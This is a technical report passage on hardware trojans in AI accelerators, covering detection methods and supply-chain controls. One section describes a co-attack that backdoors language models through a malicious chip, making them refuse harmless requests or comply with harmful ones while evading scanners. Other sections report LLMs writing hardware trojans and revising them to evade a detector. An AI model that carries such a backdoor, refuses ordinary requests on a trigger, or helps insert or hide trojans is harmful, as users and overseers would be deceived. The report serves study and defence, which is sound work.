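The researchers tried several programs that look for backdoors in models. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which examine a whole model, flagged none of the altered networks. This proves little, because they also missed the ordinary backdoor, held entirely in the weights, that the researchers used for comparison. The results for IBD-PSC and TED, which look for triggered images as a model processes them, are more informative. The two programs caught 81 to 100% of these images for the ordinary backdoor but did no better than guessing against HAMLOCK.

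Retraining the model or removing neurons that seemed unimportant did not help much either. Afterward, the one-neuron attack still worked every time, and the three-neuron attack worked at least 89.5% of the time. Retraining may even strengthen the attack. The altered model classifies triggered images correctly, so retraining has no errors on them to correct.

However, IBD-PSC and TED examined the model without the malicious chip, so they had no bad behaviour to find. A customer would do better to test the finished device. The researchers tried this with STRIP and BBCal, two programs that need only inputs and outputs, and neither did much better than chance. But both also largely missed the ordinary backdoor, so a better test of the whole device might succeed. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, co-author Swarup Bhunia recommends looking for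 malicious circuits in the finished silicon and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs. The team did not test whether chip inspection would find the trojan, though it argues that such a small circuit would escape notice.

HAMLOCK is also easier to catch than the weight-swapping trojan in one respect, because the attacker has to change the weights and their fingerprint no longer matches the customer's original. A customer who trained the model and can read the weights back from the device would notice the change. The researchers assume that reading them back is practically impossible, which may be true of a sealed chip in a car but is not true of a server whose owner loads the weights from disk. A customer who downloaded an altered model has no clean copy to compare it with.

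### Making a model slightly worse

Some attackers would be content to make a model commit more errors. A trojan that does this needs no special input, and the owner may blame the errors on the training data or the model's design. According to a summary by IEEE, the engineers' professional association, a study from the International Symposium on Quality Electronic Design predicts that such attacks will become more common and that future attackers will corrupt weights gradually, so that no single test shows a sudden drop in accuracy.

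The study asks which weights are worth corrupting. For each weight, the researchers calculated the partial derivative of the model's error, which measures how quickly the error grows as that weight changes. For a small change,

change in error ≈ partial derivative × change in weight.

Ranking the weights by this measure shows where the smallest change does the most harm, and therefore which weights a defender should protect. The researchers used the ranking to build six trojans and tested them on an FPGA running LeNet-5, a small network for reading digits. IEEE reports major losses of accuracy from small changes but gives no figures. The method requires the trained weights and some typical data, so it has the same knowledge problem as the 2018 attack. LeNet-5 is also millions of times smaller than a large language model.

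*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require the trained model. It targets FINN, an open-source program that turns a trained network into a circuit for an FPGA. Someone who tampers with FINN can make it add a trojan to any network a customer converts. The trojan counts inputs and alters the final scores once it reaches a set number. One version alters the scores for every fifth image, and another alters them for every image from the fifth onwards. The attacker only needs to know that the last layer produces the scores, which is true of nearly every classifier.

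The most damaging version, which always picks the same class, cut accuracy from 92.96% to 10.12% on handwritten digits and from 84.19% to 10% on photographs, about what random guessing would achieve with ten classes. The mildest version lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Ahmed and colleagues ran everything on a physical FPGA board. With the trojans, the digit network used up to 7.5% more of the main types of circuit element, and the larger photograph network used up to 4% more. These increases are much larger than the other attacks needed, but speed and power hardly changed.

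FINN's own checks missed the trojan because they compare the circuit with the original network on a single input and reset the circuit each time, so the counter never reaches five. Anyone who ran a thousand test images through the finished board would see the severe versions immediately. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use a larger count or a gentler change, but this would also reduce the damage. If the digit trojan forced its answer on only one image in a thousand, average accuracy would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. That might matter where each mistake could do serious harm, as in medical screening, but it would be unlikely to ruin a competitor's product.

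### Language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, feeding each token back in to produce the next, rather than choosing among a fixed set of classes. Most language models use a network design called the transformer. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier trojan for transformer accelerators that severely reduces accuracy with little extra circuitry. *CacheTrap* (2025) describes an attack that needs no malicious circuit and disturbs a language model by flipping one bit in the memory that holds the model's intermediate results.

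*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) describes the strongest trojan attack on language models so far. Four members of the team also worked on HAMLOCK. Bhunia had told Help Net Security that he expected HAMLOCK's method of recognising triggers to carry over to language models, but the team redesigned both halves of the attack.

The first difficulty was recognising the trigger, because a word can appear anywhere in a prompt and the activations it produces depend on the words around it. When the researchers made one neuron respond only moderately to the trigger, the circuit missed about a fifth of triggered prompts. When they made the neuron respond strongly enough to catch 98%, WeightWatch, a program that looks for the effects of altered weights, detected 87.5% of triggered prompts. They therefore had the circuit compare pairs of activations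 instead of looking for a large one. It checks which activation is larger in each of up to eight pairs and fires only if every comparison gives the expected result, so the individual activations can all look normal.

The second difficulty was producing a sensible answer. Raising one score can make a model classify a stop sign as a right-of-way sign, but it cannot produce a paragraph that fits the user's question. The researchers put the malicious behaviour into the model's weights and made it depend on a pattern of internal values that ordinary text should almost never produce. When the trigger appears, the chip inserts that pattern once, and the model then generates the malicious answer. The altered model behaves almost normally on a chip without the malicious circuit, and the circuit cannot cause this behaviour in an unaltered model.

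#### How well it worked

Amgain and colleagues gave the attack three goals: making the model express dislike of a topic, making it refuse harmless requests, and making it comply with harmful ones. The table gives the success rates on triggered prompts for the models they tested on all three. "Without trojan" means the same altered model with the malicious circuit inactive.

| Model | Goal | Without trojan | With trojan |
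|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (3 billion weights) | Express dislike | 0.5% | 96.7% |
| | Refuse harmless requests | 3.3% | 99.9% |
| | Comply with harmful requests | 3.1% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B (7 billion) | Express dislike | 1.2% | 90.1% |
| | Refuse harmless requests | 9.4% | 99.7% |
| | Comply with harmful requests | 0.0% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B (16 billion) | Express dislike | 1.1% | 89.3% |
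| | Refuse harmless requests | 2.8% | 93.0% |
| | Comply with harmful requests | 13.2% | 69.2% |
| Llama-2-70B (70 billion) | Express dislike | 1.3% | 96.0% |
| | Refuse harmless requests | 1.3% | 91.5% |
| | Comply with harmful requests | 10.1% | 78.2% |

The user doesn't have to type the trigger. An accelerator reads a prompt and writes an answer in separate phases, so the trojan can be triggered only by words the model writes. For example, if a user asked for a recommendation of an AI assistant and the model began to name a particular company, the trojan would change the rest of the answer. This version succeeded more than 99% of the time on the two models the researchers tested. Filtering prompts for suspicious words would not stop it.

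The defences did badly again. A recent scanner for hidden triggers found none in the altered models. WeightWatch did no better than chance, although it caught every triggered prompt when the backdoor was an ordinary weight-only one. BEAT, which detects changes in how a model refuses harmful requests, caught 93 to 97% of triggered prompts when it checked the first few words of the answer, but at most 12% when the researchers delayed the malicious part.

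The trojan sometimes fires by mistake, a weakness that the attack's high success rates obscure. With the trojan active, Qwen2.5-3B refused 5.1% of ordinary requests, up from 1.7%, and Llama-2-70B refused 7.0%, up from 1.2%. A service that answered a million ordinary requests a day with the larger model would give about 58,000 extra refusals a day, each little more than the word "No". The operator would start looking for the cause within hours. The attacks with the other two goals misfire much less visibly, so they would better suit an attacker who wanted to stay hidden.

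#### From a toy circuit to a large model

Nobody has run the complete attack on a chip with a large language model. The experiments used models of realistic size, and their high success rates show what would happen if a chip altered those activations. The researchers added the trojan circuit to an open-source FPGA design for a much smaller model, with 260,000 weights compared with Llama-2-70B's 70 billion. They used design software to estimate the circuit's size and power. The design shows that a very small accelerator could contain the necessary logic.

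The trojan is probably larger than its reported size. The altered design used only four more lookup tables, the basic logic elements of an FPGA, and six more one-bit storage cells. But one lookup table accepts about six bits of input, and comparing two 32-bit numbers involves 64 bits, so even one comparison should need more than four tables. The design software probably saved some elements elsewhere when it rearranged the circuit, and the researchers note that its results vary between runs. The trojan would still be tiny next to the 233,000 lookup tables in the whole design.

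The attacker must have the customer's weights, permission to edit them, and control over a chip built for that model. Such arrangements exist for small devices, where a supplier adapts a model and delivers it with the hardware. They are unusual for a model of 70 billion weights, which normally runs on general-purpose accelerators that the supplier made long before the model existed.

### What would be different on a data-centre GPU

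None of these teams had a malicious chip manufactured, and none tested a trojan in a data-centre GPU. A researcher can reprogram an FPGA and try again the same day, but an attacker at a foundry would have to fit the circuit into a finished layout and could not quietly correct a mistake afterwards.

The way a GPU divides up its work would be a bigger problem for an attacker than the shortage of space. FINN builds separate circuitry for each layer, so FINN-Tro's trojan always sits next to the final scores. In a GPU, the same arithmetic units work on one layer after another, and software decides which unit handles which neuron. HAMLOCK considers this problem for accelerators that run several models, and proposes that the attacker, who controls the vendor's hardware and software in its scenario, steer the altered neurons to the malicious units. On a GPU, that would mean keeping control of software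 that the vendor and its customers update for years. Large models also run across many GPUs at once. The language-model trojan recognises its trigger in one layer and acts in later ones. If those layers are on different GPUs, the two halves of the circuit would need some way to communicate.

The weight-swapping trojan from *Evil from Within* probably has the best chance of working on a general-purpose accelerator, because its designers assumed that nobody would know the model when the chip was made. Even if anyone could download the model, the attacker would have to identify a few dozen weights among billions as they passed through the chip, and get the replacement values into a guarded data centre.

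Split attacks face a different problem in a data centre. The operator loads the weights itself, so a chip supplier has no opportunity to edit them, and the altered model would have to come from wherever the operator obtains its models. But an attacker who can get an altered model to the operator could use an ordinary backdoor, with no malicious chip. In tests by Amgain and colleagues, an ordinary backdoor held entirely in the weights succeeded on 65 to 99% of triggered prompts. For that attacker, adding the chip mainly makes the backdoor harder to find, but it requires compromising two supply chains instead of one.

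## How designs and finished chips are checked for tampering

Engineers look for trojans by comparing the design code with the specification, the layout with the code, and the finished chip with the layout. Each comparison reveals only what changed between those two stages. If a dishonest engineer wrote a trojan into the design code, the layout and the chip will both match the code, so only someone who examines the code itself has a chance of finding the trojan.

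### Reviewing and simulating the design code

A chip is easiest to inspect as code because people can read it. Chip designers usually have a colleague review each change, and their software records who wrote every line. This mainly takes engineers' time. Review is good at catching a block of circuitry that has no purpose in the specification, but much worse at catching a change of a few lines that could pass for an ordinary bug.

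Simulation finds a trojan only if one of the test inputs happens to activate it. Suppose a trojan activates when a 64-bit input has one exact value. There are 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The chance that the trojan stays inactive through N random tests is

(1 − 2⁻⁶⁴)ᴺ ≈ e^(−N/2⁶⁴).

After 10¹⁵ tests, the trojan still has a 99.995% chance of going undetected. Those tests would take about 12 days at a billion per second, which is far faster than anyone can simulate a large chip. At that rate, it would take 405 years to have an even chance of hitting the trigger.

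Besides trying random inputs, testers measure which lines of code their tests have run and investigate any that never ran. This exposes a trojan in its own branch, but not one that shares a line with normal circuitry.

Writing a trojan that passes simulation no longer takes much skill. In *CITADEL* (2026), Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues used the language model GPT-5 to add trojans to five designs, including an encryption core, a simple processor and a memory controller. Every altered design compiled, and large-scale random simulation revealed none of the trojans, but they activated when the researchers supplied the right trigger. A person still chose which signal to attack and what kind of weakness to create.

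### Proving what a design can and cannot do

Formal verification checks a design with mathematical proof instead of trial inputs. An engineer states a property, such as "this unit always outputs the product of its two inputs", and a program searches for any input that would violate it. The program can find a 64-bit trigger in a small circuit quickly because it works backwards from a wrong output to the input that would cause it.

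A formal proof covers only the properties that someone has written down. A multiplier is easy to specify completely, but the circuits that schedule work and move data around an accelerator are not. Specifications also leave some situations open because the designers don't care what happens in them, so a trojan that uses one of these situations doesn't violate any requirement. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (2021) is about this kind of trojan.

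Formal verification can't prove much about a whole accelerator at once, so engineers apply it block by block. For circuits with memory, many tools only examine a limited number of clock cycles after the chip starts. A trojan that counts to a trillion before it acts would be far outside that range. Specialists can also spend months verifying one complicated block. Chip companies therefore reserve formal verification for the parts where a bug would be most expensive, and an attacker could put a trojan in a different part.

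Information-flow tracking is a related method for finding leaks. An engineer labels some data as secret, such as an encryption key, and a program traces everywhere in the circuit that the data could influence. If the key can affect a network port that should have no connection to it, the program reports the path for an engineer to inspect. The method catches hidden leaks even if their trigger is extremely rare, because it traces possible connections whether or not the trojan has activated.

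Model weights are harder to track than keys because they are supposed to influence every output of the accelerator. If an engineer labels the weights as secret, the legitimate output will trigger an alarm. The engineer then has to write an exception for that output, and a trojan could leak data through it. Tracking also doesn't help much against a trojan that only corrupts results, since it doesn't send secrets anywhere new. It also misses leaks through power consumption unless the engineer models them separately.

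### Checking bought IP cores

The buyer of an IP core has no trusted original to compare it with. If the core comes as readable code, the buyer can review and verify it as it would its own code, although its engineers know the design less well than the supplier does. If the core comes as a finished layout, the buyer can do little more than simulate it and check that it meets its specification, and a core with a well-hidden trojan will pass those checks. The buyer can also purchase the same function from two suppliers and compare how the cores behave, but this roughly doubles the cost and works only if the two cores should give identical results.

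Researchers have therefore tried to recognise trojans by their structure. A trigger typically combines many signals into one that almost never changes, which leaves a pattern in the circuit. *Third-Party Hardware IP Assurance against Trojans through Supervised Learning and Post-processing* (2021) applies machine learning to purchased cores. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) addresses the harder case where the inspector has only the network of gates that synthesis produces and no trusted chip for comparison. One line of code can turn into thousands of gates, so a trojan that is compact in the code may be scattered across the network.

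### Language models that find and write trojans

Language models have greatly improved the published detection results. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model trained further on design code to convert each module of a design into a list of numbers that captures what the code does. A smaller program then uses those numbers to predict whether the module contains a trojan. The researchers created their examples by having GPT-4.1 write four altered versions of each of about 4,000 public designs.

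The detector reached an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of trojans found. An older method scored up to 0.68 lower. The detector could also identify the malicious lines, with a score of up to 0.93.

These scores probably overstate how well the detector would work at a chip company. About 80% of the modules contained a trojan, so a program that flagged every module would score 0.89. In a real design, almost every module is clean. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, a chip with 10,000 modules would produce 100 false alarms and contain perhaps one trojan or none. GPT-4.1 wrote all the trojans, in small single-module designs, and a human attacker may write them differently.

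In *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the attacker can respond to the detector. They first improved an existing detector, which had caught none of the trojans written by language models in an earlier project. The improved version caught half of them, or up to 60% when they left out the kind that was hardest to recognise. They then asked four language models to insert four kinds of trojan into four designs. Whenever the detector caught a trojan, the model received the detector's report and tried again, for up to four attempts in total.

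Across all the models, 12.5% of the trojans evaded the detector on the first attempt and 36% after four. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, improved from 12.5% to 68.75%, while the other three reached 25% each. Sreekumar and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 64%, but this counts as detections the roughly 40% of cases in which the model never produced a working design. The detector caught less than a quarter of all the trojans. Of Claude's 16 trojans, the detector caught one, 11 evaded it, and four didn't work.

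Newer, more capable models will probably make fewer of the coding errors that stopped many of these attacks. Defenders can use these models too, but attackers have an advantage against any detector that is public or for sale, because they can keep revising a trojan until the detector misses it. A chip company could remove this advantage by building its own detector and keeping it private. The researchers used GPT-4 because they expected GPT-5's safeguards to refuse such requests, although Thangellamudi and colleagues did get trojans from GPT-5.

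Chip designers also use language models to write ordinary design code, and those models can have backdoors too. *RTLGuard* (2026) points out that a design house may use a model that another company has adapted, without being able to verify how that company trained it. When the engineer's request contains a certain trigger, such a model could add a trojan to otherwise correct code, so altered model weights could lead to altered hardware. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) describes a defence that works while the model is writing. It stayed effective on models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, and with 1% to 10% of the training data poisoned. It doesn't yet cover triggers hidden in the functional requirements, which the engineer can't leave out of the request.

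### Designs that resist tampering

Once the checked code has been turned into a layout, designers can make the layout harder for a foundry to alter. Every layout has gaps between its working circuits, which the design software fills with inactive "filler" cells. Someone at the foundry could replace these cells with a trojan. Designers can leave fewer gaps and arrange the wiring so that a new circuit can't easily connect to important signals.

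*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports a contest that tested this approach on a 7-nanometre process. Four teams, totalling 23 chip designers, hardened sample layouts, and three experts tried to insert trojans into them. Even the best layouts had some weakness the attackers could exploit. Hardening makes an attack slower and riskier, but a designer who relies on it alone has to assume that a determined foundry would succeed.

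**Split manufacturing** divides the work so that no single factory sees the whole circuit. One foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and another adds the upper layers. The first foundry then has to work out what the circuit does without seeing many of the connections between its parts. The proximity attack, published in 2013, exploits how layout software places connected gates close together to keep wires short. An attacker can guess many of the missing connections from the positions and directions of the unfinished wires. Designers can counter this by moving gates and wires away from their best positions, but this makes the chip larger and slower.

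The method suits small, specialised chips better than accelerators. For a leading accelerator, the designer would need a second factory that could precisely continue the work on wafers from the first, and neither factory would want to take responsibility for defective chips. The attacker would also have less to guess, because an accelerator has many identical arithmetic units and working out one reveals the rest.

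**Logic locking** adds gates whose behaviour depends on a secret key. The designer loads the key after the chip comes back from the foundry, and without the right key the chip computes wrong answers. The best-known break is the SAT attack from 2015, named after the type of mathematical solver it uses. The attacker needs the locked circuit and one working chip, which may be openly sold. The solver finds an input for which two keys would give different answers, and the attacker tries this input on the working chip. The answer rules out at least one key and often many more. Repeating these steps leaves only keys that work, often within hours for early locking schemes. Researchers then designed schemes in which each answer rules out very few keys, but attackers found ways to identify and remove the circuitry responsible.

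The SAT attack requires a working chip, so it is less useful for planting a trojan in the first production run. But a foundry may make the same chip for years, and it can obtain a finished one before altering a later run. The foundry also doesn't need the key to add a circuit that stops the clock. *TroLLoc* (2024) combines locking with layout hardening, so an attacker has to overcome both.

### Testing and measuring finished chips

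The factory's tests for manufacturing defects can also reveal a trojan if it is always active or has a fairly common trigger. They cost little extra because every chip goes through them anyway. Testing a finished chip is much faster than simulating it, and a billion tests a second is realistic. At that speed, which the 64-bit example assumes, testing would still take 405 years to have a 50% chance of finding the trigger.

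Ordinary use could set off the trigger sooner. If 100,000 accelerators with the same trojan each processed a billion random values a second, one of them would hit a 64-bit trigger about every two days. Real data isn't random, so the interval could be much longer or shorter. One wrong answer might also go unnoticed. An attacker who wanted to avoid accidental triggering in a large data centre would need a longer trigger, which requires a slightly larger circuit.

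Engineers can also look for an inactive trojan. Its transistors draw a little current, and each gate it attaches to an existing wire slows that wire's signal slightly. Engineers compare the suspect chip's power consumption and signal delays with those of a reference chip known to be clean. To get a reference, they measure several chips, then take them apart and inspect them under a microscope. If the chips are clean, their measurements become the standard for the rest.

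This catches fairly large trojans, or smaller ones if the tester can measure one region of the chip at a time. But two good chips of the same design can easily differ in power by several percent because of variations in manufacturing. The *HAMLOCK* trojan, which would add an estimated 0.05% or less to the power of two of its three accelerators, would be too small to distinguish from these differences. Comparing new chips with each other also fails if they all contain the same trojan, as they would after a change to the masks.

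Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, recommend routine functional and power tests because they are cheap compared with physical inspection and leave the chip intact. They also warn that these tests will miss a sufficiently rare trigger, so a buyer who needs strong assurance has to inspect the silicon itself.

### Comparing the silicon with its layout

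A laboratory can grind and etch away the silicon from the back of a chip, photograph the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope, and compare the images with the layout. This layer contains the standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that perform individual logical operations. The process destroys the chip, but it can find an added or replaced cell no matter how rare its trigger is.

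In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well this works. They used four chips, each from a different generation of manufacturing technology, and the original layouts. Because the chips were already made, one team simulated trojans by secretly making ten changes to each layout. Four of the changes replaced a working cell with filler, so that the chip appeared to contain an added cell. The other six replaced a cell with a different one. The other team then searched for the 40 differences among 3.4 million cells.

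| Chip generation | Cells | Area imaged | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

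The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, the newest of the four. Dirt was a common problem, and a single speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The false alarms are much less serious than the misses because a person can check a few hundred of them by hand.

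The study assumed that the layout was clean, so the method could not have found a trojan that was already in the design. It also examined only the lowest layer, so it would not have detected an attack that changed only the wiring above the cells.

#### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues returned to the same images to find out why the 28-nanometre chip had been harder. They compared the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots in each cell, instead of whole pictures. They averaged many images of each type of cell to remove noise. Their method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the original study had missed. On the 28-nanometre chip, it also reduced the false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91. It did badly on the 65-nanometre chip, where bright spots in the images resembled vias and caused more than 5,000 false alarms.

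This success doesn't show that the method would catch a skilled attacker, because the original team chose its replacements at random. On three of the four chips, Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that do different things but have vias in the same places. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs. In most of the pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. A sharper microscope would not necessarily help, since the cells have the same visible pattern.

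The researchers designed two versions of a small processor and altered each by swapping a few cells for nearly identical ones with the opposite function. Two swaps were enough in the 28-nanometre version and three in the 65-nanometre version. The altered processors give every program the highest privileges, so any program could read protected keys. The researchers did not manufacture the processors. This trojan is always active, so a test that attempted a forbidden operation would expose it. A trojan with a rare trigger would need many more swaps.

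The designer can solve this problem by forbidding the design software to use any cell that has a lookalike. On the 28-nanometre processor, excluding nine types of cell increased the area by only 0.013% and the power consumption by only 0.022%. The foundry could still insert one of the forbidden cells, but the design would contain no lookalike for it to replace. This doesn't protect against a foundry that alters the chemical treatment of individual transistors, because ordinary microscope images don't show such changes.

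#### From test chips to accelerators

TSMC makes Blackwell on a 4-nanometre-class process, about five generations newer than 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as cells shrink. They base this mainly on the jump between the 40- and 28-nanometre chips, and one chip is weak evidence for a trend. But smaller cells are harder to photograph clearly.

Accelerators are also much larger. The team needed 36 hours to photograph slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. At that speed, one microscope would take about 3.4 years to cover a die of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that current machines can print. Using several microscopes, or ones built for chip inspection, would reduce the time. People would also have to check about 62,000 false alarms if the die had a billion cells and the improved method raised them at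 the same rate as on the 28-nanometre chip.

### How many chips to inspect

Because this kind of inspection destroys the chip, a buyer can only inspect a sample. If a fraction f of the chips is altered and the laboratory inspects n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips are altered and the laboratory inspects 300, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A 99% chance would require 459 inspections. If only one chip in a thousand is altered, 300 inspections have a 26% chance of finding one. Inspection destroys the chips, and accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so inspecting 300 would cost around $10 million. At the speed of the 2023 study, one microscope would need about 1,000 years to photograph them.

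A change to the masks is much easier to find by random sampling, because it is in every chip and one perfect inspection would reveal it. A foundry that altered the masks to attack a single customer would therefore risk discovery by anyone who bought a chip made from them. Random sampling is very unlikely to catch someone who intercepts a shipment and alters three machines, so buyers have to rely on other protections, such as control over shipments.

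The formula holds only if the laboratory recognises every altered chip it inspects. If it overlooks half of them at random, the chance in the first example falls from 95% to 78%, and inspecting more chips makes up the difference. More inspections don't help if a trojan's cells look identical to the right ones, because the laboratory would miss that trojan in every chip.

### X-ray imaging

X-rays pass through metal and silicon, so they could image a chip without destroying it. No X-ray lens can focus sharply enough to show the finest wiring, so researchers use a technique called ptychography. They move the chip through the beam in tiny overlapping steps, record the pattern of scattered X-rays at each step, and use a computer to work out which structure would produce those patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image, including the wiring layers that a microscope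 image of the lowest layer leaves out.

The sharpest images come from synchrotrons, particle accelerators the size of a large building that produce very intense X-rays. In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) describe how their team began in 2017 with a sliver 10 micrometres wide, cut from an Intel processor that cost about $50. The team then built an instrument that tilts the chip in the beam, so no cutting is needed. As a test, they put a small error into a layout file, and the mismatch between the file and the X-ray image of the real chip was obvious.

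Speed is the main obstacle. Imaging an area 40 micrometres wide at a resolution of 19 nanometres took the team 60 hours. At that rate, an 800-square-millimetre die would take about 3,400 years. Levi and Aeppli expected better X-ray sources and optics to make the beam 10,000 times more intense one day. Even then, the die would take about four months, and it would be too large for their instrument, which can scan at most 12 by 12 millimetres. A coarse scan would be much faster but could not show individual transistors.

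The resolution of X-ray imaging has improved faster than its speed. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports images with 4-nanometre resolution, but the sample was less than 5 micrometres wide and the team had cut it out of the chip with an ion beam. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, write that such methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They are trying to speed up imaging by exploiting the regular structure of a chip's flat layers. This would also reduce the X-ray dose, which can damage the chip.

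Researchers are also developing equipment that doesn't require a synchrotron. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory instrument at NIST, the US standards institute, that imaged a chip from the old 130-nanometre generation at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres. Imaging 1,200 cubic micrometres, far less than a grain of sand, took just over 10 hours, down from 240 hours with the previous detector. The team first had to thin the chip to a few micrometres, so the method still damages the chip. *BeST*, published in November 2026, describes how a team at the German synchrotron PETRA III imaged one region of a 40-nanometre microcontroller, also after thinning it from the back.

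Levi has repeatedly predicted rapid progress. In IEEE Spectrum's *3D X-ray Tech for Easy Reverse Engineering of ICs*, he said that with "a few more years" of work, a machine could produce the full circuit diagram of any chip placed in it. In 2022, he and Aeppli expected improvements over the next few years to allow scans of entire chips within hours. In USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024), he saw "no real barrier" to offering such scans as a service, given a few upgrades. The physics may well allow such scans, but no published experiment has come close to scanning a whole accelerator at the resolution needed to find a small trojan. For now, X-rays are most useful to an inspector who already suspects a particular part of a chip.

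## How factories, packaging plants and shipments are controlled

Fully inspecting an accelerator would take years of microscope time and destroy it, so buyers rely mostly on controls over the people and places that handle it. A factory can limit who enters a room or opens a design file, and it can keep a record of who held each part and when, known as the chain of custody. This evidence about the chip is indirect, because an auditor who finds locked doors, complete logs and the right number of boxes can conclude only that nobody had much opportunity to alter the contents.

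### Inside the foundry

Foundries had a commercial reason to guard designs long before anyone worried about trojans. TSMC makes chips for both NVIDIA and AMD, and either would leave if its layouts reached the other. Foundries therefore keep customers' files apart, let only the staff assigned to a product open them, and log each access. Wafers travel between machines in sealed pods on overhead rails, and a central system records which machine processed each batch, with which settings and for how long.

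These measures also make tampering harder. An employee who wanted to add a circuit would have to change the mask data before the factory makes the mask, because inspection machines compare the finished mask with that data. The change would leave a log entry, but this helps only if somebody reads the log. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former TSMC engineers over the theft of secrets about the company's 2-nanometre process. TSMC's monitoring detected the unauthorised activity only after the engineers had copied the material.

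Factory machines can also carry malware. In August 2018, a variant of the WannaCry virus spread through TSMC's plants from a newly installed machine and interrupted production. SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment, published E187 in 2022, a security standard that TSMC helped write. It specifies that equipment makers should deliver machines with a supported operating system, protected network connections, defences against malware and security logging. AI accelerators benefit because they pass through the same machines as other chips. The standard does little to protect against employees who are authorised to use the machines.

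Independent auditors scrutinise chips for bank cards and passports much more closely. Under an international scheme called Common Criteria, they visit the design offices, the foundry and the test plant to check things such as visitor records and the destruction of rejected dies. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, also certifies individual sites. Card issuers demand these certificates because a thief may hold a card for months and try to extract its keys. Data-centre GPUs do not normally go through this process, even when their foundry is certified for smart-card work.

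### The Trusted Foundry programme

The United States built a separate system for military chips. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, accredits "trusted" suppliers for each step from design and mask making to packaging and testing. According to DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, these suppliers provide an assured chain of custody and prevent deliberate and accidental changes. Pentagon rules require an accredited supplier for any chip designed or made specially for a particular military use. The list published in 2024 had 83 American companies, according to Chen and Shen's *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms*.

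The main foundry in the programme is GlobalFoundries, which IBM paid $1.5 billion to take over its chip business. I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* describes the third such contract in a row. Military customers can choose among several levels of protection, from the company's standard safeguards, through export-compliant handling, to the programme's highest grade.

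A panel of 27 experts convened at the request of Congress concluded that the programme keeps classified information from people who shouldn't see it, but gives no additional assurance by itself (Coleman, 2023, *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*). The panel wrote that it is reasonable to assume that staff with security clearances have not sabotaged the process, but impossible to prove it. This claim is much weaker than DMEA's but more convincing, because a clearance is evidence about a person and only indirectly about the chips that person makes.

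#### Trusting data instead of people

The Pentagon has been trying to move to a method it calls quantifiable assurance, in which analysts would search a factory's production data for signs of tampering. Automated factories already collect this data because they measure every step closely to find defects. If a batch of wafers waited unexpectedly long between two steps, someone may have had time to alter it. Analysts would also look for batches that the factory treated differently from the rest, and check whether it made more chips than the customer ordered.

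The Department of Defense has been slow to move away from its Trusted Foundry model. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that the department had missed a January 2021 deadline for the new standards. The NSA had declined to help lead the work because it could not expand its capacity in time. According to the Inspector General, a Pentagon research director had already declared the old approach a failure in May 2020.

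By August 2023 the new method was still a prototype. Coleman's panel disliked its name, arguing that nobody can quantify assurance. The panel thought the method was promising for modern factories, where requiring cleared staff would be expensive and add little, but of little value in old plants without automation. The method also depends on foundries' willingness to share their data. The panel recommended keeping both approaches, because data checks offer no special protection for secrets.

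For the most advanced chips, the panel considered masks and wafers the least vulnerable part of the process, because they would be extremely difficult to alter without detection. It put the highest risk in design, verification, packaging, testing and configuration, and noted that past security efforts had concentrated on the foundry. This is expert opinion, and some of the experts came from the chip industry. But an attack through the masks would probably need a large team, which supports the panel's view that they are less vulnerable.

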